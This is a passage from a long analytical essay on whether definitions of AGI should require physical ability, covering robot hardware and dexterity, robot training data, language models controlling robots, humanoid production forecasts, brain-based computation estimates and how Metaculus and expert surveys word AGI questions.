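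Sanders doubted that existing robots could do most human jobs even with a human-level mind in charge. Human bodies repair themselves, last for decades, need little maintenance and very little energy, and are full of sensors. He pointed out that companies could already put human minds in charge of robots, since plenty of people around the world would gladly steer one for $1 an hour, but hardly anyone hires them to do it.

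Christiano replied that by "powerful" he had meant better than human level, and that he assumed human-level AGI would need cheap, humanlike bodies. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because the rarity of remote-controlled robots is evidence only about what minds like ours can do with them, not what a much smarter mind could do. Christiano also considered robots a digression and cared more about whether AI would automate research, which he thought would bring AGI much closer.

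Binder says that teleoperation has been worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, and lists the handling of radioactive material since the late 1940s, undersea construction, and surgery. These examples show that a machine under competent control can do skilled work, but not that a cheap general-purpose robot can.

Binder's own figures make it harder to explain why teleoperation is rare. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If remote workers paid $1 an hour controlled the robot in shifts, it would still pay for itself in just over six weeks. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500. If such robots could do a person's job under competent control, companies would have a strong reason to hire remote operators now.

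So something other than intelligence seems to be missing, but it may be the controls rather than the body. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who says that operators can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists, have no sense of touch, and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. An AI system would need no headset or joystick and could read the robot's sensors directly, though it would still be limited to the sensors installed. Cheap humanoids may also be so new that companies haven't got around to trying.

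Sanders's argument is therefore good evidence that human-level AI couldn't have taken over most manual jobs with the robots of 2023, but weaker evidence about how long AI would take to design better robots.

### Poor brains or poor bodies?

Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but few of them do useful work. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, debate whether the main cause is inadequate AI or inadequate hardware. Ajeya Cotra, who is now at the AI evaluation group METR, leans toward inadequate AI, which she thinks was also the main obstacle for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would quickly make existing robots useful.

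Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks robot bodies are a long way from good enough. One problem is the hands. Dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force.

Brooks makes this case in more detail, arguing that humanoids will need a better sense of touch than anyone has yet built. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a video from touch researcher Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she gets, and takes four times as long. Brooks concludes that humanoids are more than ten years from being profitable at work that requires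 even minimal dexterity.

But she did light the match, though slowly and clumsily, after losing the feeling in her fingertips. She could still feel with the rest of her hand. Binder points to amputees who farm and weld with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers worked by a cable. The comparison is imperfect, because they may still have one good hand and can feel the pull of the cable, but it suggests that a good brain can do a lot with a poor hand. Brooks is also criticizing companies that want humanoids to step into human jobs without any change to the workplace, not robots in general. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines for them, for example with bigger knobs.

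Lee also worries about repair. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and break down after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. A $30,000 robot that wore out after one week of continuous work would cost about $180 an hour, and nobody would use it in place of a person. If it lasted two years, it would cost less than $2 an hour. Binder's finding that expensive robots barely slow growth doesn't resolve this, because it applies to an economy that has already replaced its workers. Lee is concerned with the transition to that economy, when each robot has to compete with a person on price.

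Lee also mentions Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver lunch along sidewalks at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. They worked, and he doesn't think they needed a technological breakthrough, but they still aren't everywhere. He suspects that maintenance and thin profit margins held the company back. Better AI wouldn't directly fix either problem, although it might design a robot that breaks down less.

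A lack of know-how might hold AI back even if its robots were excellent. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on these tasks by then, because automating them is profitable, and that a generally intelligent system could also work things out by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

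Both replies are plausible, but both require AI to spend time in the factory before running it. This is a problem for the step in AI 2027 where AI coaches unskilled people through their phones. Coaching might work well on a building site, but in a chip factory the AI would have to learn some of what it needs to know from the workers.

### The shortage of robot data

Robots have nothing comparable to the internet data that language models learned from. People commonly teach a robot by steering it through a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times while a computer records the movements. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) describes a vicious circle in which people won't buy a robot until it is useful, it won't be useful without data, and the data come from robots that people have bought. Cars avoided this problem because people drove them anyway, which produced the data.

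Brooks thinks that much of the data companies collect is the wrong kind. Before AI learned to handle speech, images and text, engineers had spent decades finding ways to store and transmit them while keeping the information people need. Nobody has done this for touch. Figure and Tesla, which make humanoid robots, have turned to videos of people doing chores, but while these videos show where the fingers go, they don't show how hard they press.

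Robots need data to become useful and have to be used to produce it, but this problem may be starting to ease. Dream Labs says that a capable pair of robot arms can now cost as little as $2,000, and that its Dream-1 model, released in October 2026, can control robots it has never encountered. If so, a new robot could be of some use before it had produced any data of its own.

Kokotajlo expects the shortage of robot data to matter little once superintelligence exists, because such a system would by definition learn from as little data as people do. That follows if the definition includes efficient learning. But today's models became good at desk work by learning from far more text than anyone could read. If AI reaches superhuman research ability the same way, it could still need enormous amounts of robot data, and robots would lag until enough of them had worked long enough to collect it.

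### How AI controls a robot

Many current robot systems use two models. A vision-language model takes images of the scene and an instruction such as "clear the table", and breaks the instruction into steps. A faster model turns each step into movements, using the latest camera images to correct the motion as it goes. Engineers often train the faster model on recordings of people operating robots. Models that turn images and an instruction directly into movements are called vision-language-action models.

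A general language model such as Claude or GPT can write a program to control a robot. In one recent test, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that made a two-armed robot pour water, wipe a whiteboard and lift a trash bag. At set points, the program used the model to find a target in the camera image, and ordinary control software calculated how to move the joints to reach it. After practice in simulation, the programs succeeded on the real robot 85.6% of the time.

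In August 2025, Anthropic had eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) describe a second phase of the project, in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked with almost no human help. According to AI Beat (2026), it completed the four tasks that everyone had finished in 9 minutes and 35 seconds. The earlier team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it 361.

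Those tasks were mostly connecting to sensors and writing software, which language models are good at. Benzinga reports that Opus 4.7 could put the dog in position to push the ball but couldn't control the push well enough to bring the ball back.

### Results on unfamiliar tasks

The most useful tests for this argument give a robot tasks it hasn't practiced. Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026) reports that WALL-OSS-1.0 completed 55.1% of 312 tasks on real robots without demonstrations or extra training for any of them. The Chinese company X Square Robot announced this vision-language-action model on November 23. The tasks included using tools, handling unfamiliar objects and coordinating two arms. X Square did give the model extra training to sort parcels for a customer.

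Other companies have shown what their robots can do without giving success rates. Adcock (2026), the head of Figure, posted four hours of video of a humanoid working in 30 rented homes that it had never entered. 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026) describes a robot running GEN-1.5, the successor to Generalist's GEN-1. Researchers taught it to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot turned the banana sideways and swept with it.

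General language models have recently overtaken models built for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one index and ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first and Claude Fable 5.2 second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. It measures progress by the odds that the best system outscores π0, a 2024 robot model. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, and since September they have doubled about every five weeks, to about 100 to 1. But a system can outscore π0 and still be unreliable. On a test with real robots, the top language model fully finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computation, or $230 an hour.

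Playground's data also support the view that robot skill follows from general ability. Across 21 language models, those that are better at writing software are usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But the newest leading models control robots much better than their coding scores predict, and Playground believes their developers trained them for it.

Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose from 79 to 86, and the odds of winning at robot control rose about sixfold. Between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, the coding percentile rose much more, from 64 to 84, but the odds of winning at robot control rose only by a factor of about 1.5. General ability seems to help, but the largest recent gains in robot control probably came from people deliberately working on robots.

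Whole jobs are harder than single tasks. Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports on Robots' Last Exam, a test released on November 28 in which models do jobs such as making bubble tea, brewing coffee and working a checkout in simulated workplaces. The models get an order to fill but no list of steps. In one version, the model controls two free-floating grippers. In the other, it controls a simulated two-armed robot on a moving base and has to work within the limits of the robot's joints.

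| Model | Jobs finished with floating grippers | Jobs finished with a robot body |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Six other models also finished no jobs with the robot body. In Cotra's terms, this looks more like a failure of the brain than of the body, because a simulated arm doesn't run out of battery or wear out. The models often failed even with floating grippers, when they didn't have to control an arm. Their developers may be able to fix the failures with the arm fairly quickly by giving them better control software, as in the whiteboard test.

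Small mistakes also add up over long jobs. Opus 5.5 completed nearly half of 80 single steps when each began from a correct starting point. In a whole job, it had to start each step from whatever it had left behind, such as loose coffee grounds or a crooked cup. A system that gets each step right half the time will finish about 3% of five-step jobs. To finish 90%, it has to get each step right about 98% of the time. Fable 5.2 did best, partly because it wrote code to examine its camera images and constantly checked its work, and it took about five hours per job.

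### How many robots factories could make

Even a perfect controller needs machines to control. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output has doubled every six months, but they don't trust this trend, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. (By November 2026, Exame reports, Chinese factories were assembling a humanoid every ten minutes. One production line that kept this up for 2,000 hours a year would make 12,000.)

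The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears between a motor and a joint that reduce speed and increase force. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid needs six of one type and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first and 2 million of the second each year, so either type would limit output to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers got all of them.

They then suppose that robots become able to do most manual tasks and that demand jumps at the end of 2027. Building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. An American car plant, however, can switch to a new product in 6 to 10 months. Much of 2028 would therefore go into building capacity. Makers of reducers could plausibly raise their output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. The table compares the resulting estimates with the other figures.

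| Source of the figure | Robots a year |
|---|---|
| Actual output, 2025 | 16,000 humanoids |
| Limit set by the current supply of reducers | 500,000 humanoids |
| End of 2030, "clearly achievable" | 1.5–3 million humanoids |
| End of 2030, plausible | 5–10 million humanoids |
| End of 2028 in AI 2027 | 12 million robots of all kinds |
| Needed for AI to do 10% of the world's work, according to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 40 million robots |

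Five to ten million a year is at most a quarter of what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require. But if output then doubled every year, it would reach 40 million by the end of 2032 or 2033, ten years before their deadline. On the same schedule, demand could jump as late as the end of 2037 and output would still reach 40 million in time. Yearly doubling is a strong assumption, since production of drones and wheeled robots has recently taken about three years to double. Still, 40 million looks more achievable than it did in 2023, and the harder question seems to be whether robots will become useful enough to cause the jump in demand.

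Better hands would make these production numbers harder to reach. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid has simple hands, whereas Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand. If most companies followed Tesla, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers, and factories could make correspondingly fewer robots. But many of the robots do not need to be humanoid. The world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners, so making a million robots a month would be impressive only if they could do a wide range of work.

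Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they leave out robots that build other robots. Both assumptions make their estimates lower than those of people who expect an industrial explosion. Lee's expectations are lower still. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype as capable as a person to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

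The jump in demand that Denain and Rivière imagine could be a year away. Playground projects that if progress continues for another year at its pace since September, the top system will finish about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. In the faster case, each success would take about 3 minutes and cost about $12. That is still $240 an hour, because the projection assumes that the system fails less often, not that it becomes cheaper to run. Dedicated robot models can be far cheaper, with Dream-1 starting at $3 an hour, so the price would fall sharply if such models caught up with the top system.

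## What a design saves by leaving out motor control

A developer can build a system with no motor control or proprioception and use it only for desk work, instead of waiting for better robots. That should appeal to anyone short of computing power, data or money. The savings depend on how much of these resources it takes to control a body, and one way to estimate this is to look at how much of the human brain controls the body.

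### The brain as a yardstick

In 2020 no AI system came close to general human ability, so some forecasters used the brain to estimate how much computation a system with that ability would need. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to match the brain at any cognitive task. The main method starts with synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and a signal crosses each one about 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. If one operation can represent each crossing, the total is 10^13 to 10^15 operations a second.

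Carlsmith found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible after allowing for learning and for more complicated behavior inside neurons. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. Ajeya Cotra drew on this analysis to estimate when developers could *train* transformative AI, which takes far more computation than running it.

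Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which sits at the back of the head and coordinates movement. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives an average of 86 billion neurons for the whole brain, only 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. *The human cerebellum has much more surface area* (San Diego State University, 2020) quotes 69 billion for the cerebellum, which takes up only about a tenth of the brain's volume. If the computation required is proportional to the number of neurons, and a system without a body can do without a cerebellum, it would need only the computation of the remaining 17 billion neurons. That is 17/86 of the total, a fivefold saving, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

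In 2020, a chip that performed 10^14 operations a second cost about $10,000. If matching the brain takes 10^15 operations a second, leaving out the cerebellum would reduce the requirement from ten of these chips to two. But Carlsmith's plausible range runs from a tenth of a chip to a thousand chips, so the saving is small compared with the uncertainty about the total.

Synapses are probably a better thing to count than neurons. Carlsmith's estimate depends on them, and *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022), a researcher's blog post, likewise treats them as the main counterpart of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The average neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, but nearly all the neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells, which typically have only about four inputs each. The 69 billion granule cells therefore receive only about 0.3 trillion synapses.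 The cerebellum's roughly 15 million Purkinje cells, with perhaps 200,000 inputs each, add another 3 trillion.

The cerebellum's total is about 3% of Carlsmith's lower figure for the whole brain, which is 100 trillion synapses. These are rough textbook numbers, but even if the cerebellum had five times as many synapses, leaving it out would save only about a sixth of the computation, or less than 0.1 orders of magnitude.

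Neuron counts can be a misleading guide to how much computation it takes to match a brain. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant's brain has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human brain, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum. If neuron count were the measure, matching an elephant would take three times as much computation as matching a person.

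### What else the cerebellum does

Even a correct figure for the cerebellum would not be a figure for motor control. *Small but Mighty* (Fiez and Stoodley, 2024) explains that the cerebellum's outer parts connect with areas of the cortex that handle language and other kinds of thinking. People with a damaged cerebellum can still move, though their movements are clumsy and badly timed, so other parts of the brain must be able to command movement without it. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which the same neurons in the visual cortex of mice represented both the pictures the mice saw and the movements they made. It would be hard to remove motor control from a brain like that and leave the rest intact.

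Fiez and Stoodley report that every well-studied case of a person born without a cerebellum involved problems with both movement and cognition, and they call the popular story that such people are perfectly normal a myth. These people walked late and spoke unclearly, but they were also slow to learn language and did badly at school. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a designer could leave out the cerebellum, which holds four-fifths of the brain's neurons, and lose only coordination. The cases don't show that an AI system needs an equivalent of the cerebellum, since engineers may be able to get the same abilities in other ways.

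Fiez and Stoodley also suggest that the cerebellum helps the rest of the brain learn from few examples, which they contrast with the amount of text that language models need. When it controls movement, the cerebellum seems to predict the result of each action and correct itself when the prediction is wrong. They think it may do the same for language and thought. If they are right, a developer short of data might want to copy the cerebellum's way of learning even for a system that will never move.

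### How little computation control takes

Robots are a better guide than brains to how much computation motor control needs, because engineers know how much their controllers use. In the 2023 discussion with Sanders, Paul Christiano observed that good motor control had needed very little. He thought that traditional controllers like those of Boston Dynamics moved robots more competently than small animals move, with only about one operation per synapse, and that learned controllers with a few hundred thousand artificial neurons already seemed comparable to insects. He was objecting to the forecast for 2043, which as he read it allowed millions of operations every time a synapse fires. His examples are mostly about walking and simple grasping, so they don't show that lighting a match would take as little computation.

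Newer robot systems use much larger models, but most of the parameters are used to interpret the scene. In Figure's Helix system, announced in February 2025, a model with 7 billion parameters interpreted camera images and instructions 7 to 9 times a second, and a model with 80 million parameters controlled the upper body 200 times a second. Both ran on chips inside the robot. The control model had about 1% of the parameters but a larger share of the computation, because it ran about 25 times as often.

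Other robot systems are also small enough to run locally. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) describes a robot that takes its instructions from a 27-billion-parameter model on a single workstation. The leading AI companies run their best models in data centers, though they generally don't publish the models' sizes. A company that already trains such models would therefore save very little computation at run time by leaving out a fast controller.

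Leaving out motor control can even make a robot more expensive to run. A general model can steer a robot by writing the gripper's next position as text, then looking at new camera images and writing the position after that. This works surprisingly well in simulation. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 57.1% of attempts on a benchmark of 120 tasks, compared with 28.0% for the best vision-language-action model listed. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts at tasks that require memory, compared with 60.8% for the best entry on the leaderboard, a 9-billion-parameter model trained for those tasks.

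But the general model has to reason at length about movements that a dedicated controller makes almost automatically. On the hardest tasks in Playground's index, running it can cost more than 70 times as much per hour as running Dream-1.

### Why a grip needs a fast loop

A robot holding a cup repeatedly reads the positions of its joints, the load on its motors and any touch sensors, compares them with what it intended, and adjusts the motors. Each cycle has to finish before the situation changes much. If the grip fails completely, the cup falls ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. That is about 0.1 millimeters in 5 milliseconds and 5 centimeters in 100 milliseconds. A controller that runs 200 times a second has a chance to tighten the grip before anyone would notice a slip. The cup hits the floor within a second, so a model that takes several seconds to answer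 would respond too late to catch it.

Delay also makes the corrections worse. When a shower takes several seconds to respond to the tap, people tend to turn it too hot, then too cold, because each adjustment is based on an earlier temperature. A robot arm acting on old readings can overshoot in the same way and start to shake. Sending the readings to a distant data center adds delay and makes the robot depend on its connection. For these reasons Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, still sees a place for small specialized models on the robot's own computer, according to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026).

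Many tasks don't need such quick reactions. A robot arm that has stopped above a table can wait while a model computes its next move. Vision can also partly replace proprioception when there is time, as it did for Ian Waterman. The fast loop matters most when the robot is balancing, catching something or pressing against an object.

### Using a controller as a tool

A system without motor control can leave the fast loop to separate software, much as it might use a calculator. *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a general model 14 tools, which the model uses by writing short Python programs. One tool finds an object in the camera images, and another measures its position. A third moves the gripper to a chosen position, while ordinary control software handles the joints, as in the whiteboard test. The model can first check whether the arm would reach the target or hit anything.

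The model receives crude proprioceptive feedback as text. After closing the gripper, for example, it may read that the gripper is holding something about 3.4 centimeters wide. If the arm stalls or drops the object, the software stops the rest of the program so the model can look again.

With these tools and nothing written for particular tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 69.9% of attempts on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark. It scored 22.5% with the benchmark team's own software, though the two evaluations were not identical. On real two-armed robots, Gao and colleagues' system succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts. Adapting it to those robots took only 907 lines of code beyond the shared software and a service that plans and carries out the movements. A model built without motor control can therefore still use a robot later, provided that someone else has built a good controller.

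The arrangement has limits. The simulated tests paused the world while the model was running, but real objects would keep moving. Slipping grasps caused most of the remaining failures, and Gao and colleagues say better instructions to the model can't fix these because the slips originate in the layers beneath its tools.

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., 2026) finds a similar pattern when GPT-6 Astra chooses the numerical movement commands itself. The researchers had the model state the purpose of each action, then classified the failures across 12 benchmarks. Only 0.2% of failed actions contradicted the stated choice of object, category or order. The common problems were failed grasps, badly aligned parts and collisions. This is a little like damage to the cerebellum, in that the goal is clear but the movement is clumsy.

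However, it eventually corrected 57.7% of the failures that Du and colleagues analyzed, and about half of its successful attempts included at least one failed action. Slow control is good enough for a task that allows a second try, such as picking up a block, but probably not for carrying a full cup of coffee.

### What OpenAI saved by quitting robotics

Leaving out motor control saves much more on data, hardware and testing than on running a controller, as OpenAI's experience shows. In October 2019, OpenAI demonstrated a robotic hand that could unscramble a Rubik's Cube. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* reports that the model behind the hand had 13,000 years of cumulative experience, and that the best version solved the cube about 20% to 60% of the time. That experience came from simulation, so learning to control a hand by trial and error can take a great deal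 of computation even if running the finished controller takes little.

A year later, OpenAI decided to stop its robotics research. The decision became public in July 2021, when co-founder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast. He said a lack of data was holding robotics back, while other fields had plenty. He also thought pretraining, in which a model learns general patterns from a large body of existing data, provided "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'" than the company's earlier approach. He said a robotics company would probably have continued, but OpenAI wanted to build AGI. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter doesn't exclude physical work, so such work remained part of the company's goal even though its plan for reaching that goal left out robots.

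OpenAI began hiring for a new robotics team in 2024, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Rebooting Its Robotics Team* (2024). Dir.bg's *OpenAI тихо влезе в роботиката* reports that OpenAI opened a laboratory in San Francisco in February 2025, where about 100 people mainly collect and process training data. Working in three shifts, they steer robot arms by remote control to put bread in toasters and fold clothes, and OpenAI judges them by how many hours of good data they produce.

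If all 100 operated robots for 2,000 hours a year, they would record 200,000 hours, or about 23 years of experience. At that rate, they would need more than 500 years to match the Rubik's Cube hand's simulated experience. A model probably learns more from an hour with a real robot than from a simulated hour, but a company can't collect real hours faster by buying faster chips.

A large company could afford this labor. At $50 an hour, those 200,000 hours would cost $10 million a year, while Infobae reports that OpenAI's operating loss was $10.9 billion in a single recent quarter. A small developer would find $10 million much harder to pay, and would also have to buy and maintain the robots. Designing new robots adds further costs. Engadget's *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* reports that the company is recruiting people to develop its own actuators, manufacture robots and organize a supply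 chain. A developer whose system only drafts contracts avoids the expense of the labor, the robots and their design.

Testing is also slower with real machines. A simulated benchmark can run thousands of attempts in parallel and reset itself after each one, but a person may have to reset a real setup by hand and make sure nobody gets hurt. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that early trials of GPT-6 Astra on real robot arms never completed the official test. The researchers kept records of 33 trials from around the time of a safety stop, and only one fully succeeded.

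In November 2026 OpenAI broke up its robotics team again, this time because its general models had proved useful for robots. The researchers joined the main research group, and the hardware staff moved to the part of the company that makes products. OpenAI says this will speed up its work on robots, and it still hopes to demonstrate a humanoid in 2027. It is also trying to control its costs, and Sam Altman has told staff to drop "side quests", so the change may be partly to save money.

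OpenAI's decision to leave robotics in 2020 looks sensible in hindsight, since the models it built instead can now control robots better than many dedicated systems. We can't tell from one company's history whether OpenAI would have progressed faster if it had kept the team. But it did give up some experience that is hard to get quickly. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs Walden Robotics, points out that robotics companies already have machines working in places like factories, and that data from those machines help them adapt to each new job.

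## How the definition changes the forecast date

If a definition requires both cognitive and physical ability, AI meets it only when the later of the two arrives. Adding a physical requirement can therefore only delay the forecast date or leave it unchanged. The length of the delay depends on how long good robots would take to follow cognitive AI.

### Multiplying two probabilities

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will be able to do all desk work by 2030, and a 40% chance that, if it can, it will also be able to do physical work by then. The chance of both is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%. Without changing these estimates, the forecaster can call AGI by 2030 likely or unlikely, depending on whether the definition requires physical work.

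The table extends the example to other years. All the numbers are invented.

| By the end of | Desk work | Physical work, if AI can do desk work | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 2030 | 70% | 40% | 28% |
| 2032 | 80% | 65% | 52% |
| 2035 | 90% | 80% | 72% |

This forecaster's median, the date by which the event is as likely as not, is 2028 for desk work and about 2032 for both.

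The 40% has to be the chance of good robots *given* that AI can do desk work. Suppose the forecaster thinks robots would have only a 5% chance by 2030 without such AI. The overall chance of good robots is then 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 29.5%. Multiplying that by 70% gives about 21%, which is too low, because it counts the difficulty of automating desk work twice. (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten conditional probabilities in this way to reach 0.4%.)

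Most of the dispute about whether robots will follow from cognitive ability is about the third column. People who expect automated research to solve robotics would put these numbers close to 100% within a few years of AI mastering desk work. If AI mastered desk work tomorrow, they would expect good robots much sooner than they do now, while someone who thinks the obstacles are touch sensors and repair costs might hardly change their forecast.

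### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions about when the first "general AI" and the first "weakly general AI" will appear. Only the general AI question requires a robot. The weakly general AI question was originally about AGI with no qualifier, as the wording of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* shows. The prediction market Manifold has a copy of the general AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, with the same conditions. In both cases, a single "unified" system has to meet all four conditions.

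| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Exams | 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to | At least 75% in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average |
| Another test | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, reading from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems right on the first try |
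| Game or robot | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions |
| Median at the end of March 2026 | February 2028 | August 2032 |
| Median in June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Middle half of the June forecast | November 2026 to March 2032 | March 2029 to June 2041 |

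The June figures come from Metaculus, where about 1,700 people had forecast a date for weakly general AI and about 1,900 had forecast one for general AI. Both medians were a few months later than in March, and the gap between them was still about four and a half years.

That gap may not all be extra time for robotics, because the Turing tests differ too. Passing a two-hour interrogation by hostile judges is much harder than fooling the judges of a chatbot contest. AI can now do research mathematics, so the exams and programming problems are probably not causing the delay, and the Turing test and the Ferrari are the conditions most likely to decide the date of general AI. The Ferrari accounts for nearly the whole gap if forecasters expect a system to pass the harder Turing test in 2028, but for very little of it if they expect that in 2032. We can't tell from the medians which date they expect,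 and the two groups of forecasters aren't identical.

A Turing test is also an odd milestone, because a system can fail by answering too fast or knowing too much, and companies have little commercial reason to train a model to pass as human for two hours. Both dates may therefore fall after AI can do the work people care about.

Metaculus could measure how much its robotics test, assembling a model Ferrari, delays the forecast for general AI by asking the same people for dates with and without that test. If they expected a system to pass the other three tests in 2031 and all four in 2033, the robotics test would add two years to the forecast.

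### Does one model car show general physical skill?

The question about general AI requires "general robotic capabilities", but a single demonstration is enough. The developers can use any "appropriate actuators", so they could build arms specifically to handle small screws and thin plastic. They may not need to demonstrate anything, because a credible statement that the system could meet the conditions also counts.

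An unreliable robot could satisfy the condition, which requires only one success. Suppose the kit takes 200 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time. It will finish about 13% of the kits it starts, so given 20 kits, it has a 94% chance of finishing at least one. Its developers could publish a video of that success, but nobody would use a robot commercially if it ruined seven of every eight kits.

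Even a robot that succeeded every time would show only that it can assemble things at a bench. It might be unable to lift a patient, or to find the coffee in a stranger's kitchen as Wozniak's test requires. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives a 76% chance that whatever system eventually meets the conditions won't deserve to be called AGI. The market had only seven traders, and its creator decides the outcome by personal judgment.

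Still, building the Ferrari is harder than most tests robots take today. It requires a long sequence of precise steps, and no model tested on Robots' Last Exam completed a whole job with a robot's body. A system that built the car on its first try, with ordinary robot arms and no practice on that kit, would have shown considerable physical skill.

The question requires a unified system, not one "cobbled together" from parts that each specialize in one of the tests. This could rule out designs that leave motor control to separate software. A language model that calls on a general-purpose arm controller would probably still qualify, since the controller is useful for much more than model cars, and the language model could report its progress and name the parts as it went. A system could then count as "general AI" even though its central model had no motor control of its own.

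### What wording did to expert surveys

AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers about the future, asks about two similar milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. (Karnofsky quoted a less demanding definition of the same term, which covered most professions.) "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. For both milestones, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

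A survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023 gave median forecasts of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor. In the survey a year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164.

Robotics can't explain the 69-year gap between the 2023 forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and full automation, because both definitions include physical work. The forecasts also put full automation later, which is inconsistent. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and full automation should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence.

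The questions leading up to each forecast may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents consider several particular occupations, including one they expect to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined automating a surgeon may give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. People also tend to give later dates when they estimate the probability of an event by a certain year than when they name the year in which it reaches a certain probability.

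Two nearly equivalent descriptions produced answers 69 years apart, about 15 times the gap between the Metaculus questions, so every date in this debate calls for caution. If researchers had answered one question about cognitive work and another about all work, a difference of ten or twenty years between their answers might have shown little about robots.

Jason Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* on a more recent survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with its panel of experts and skilled forecasters between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Its definition of AGI covered only non-physical work. AI had to outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of that work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050.

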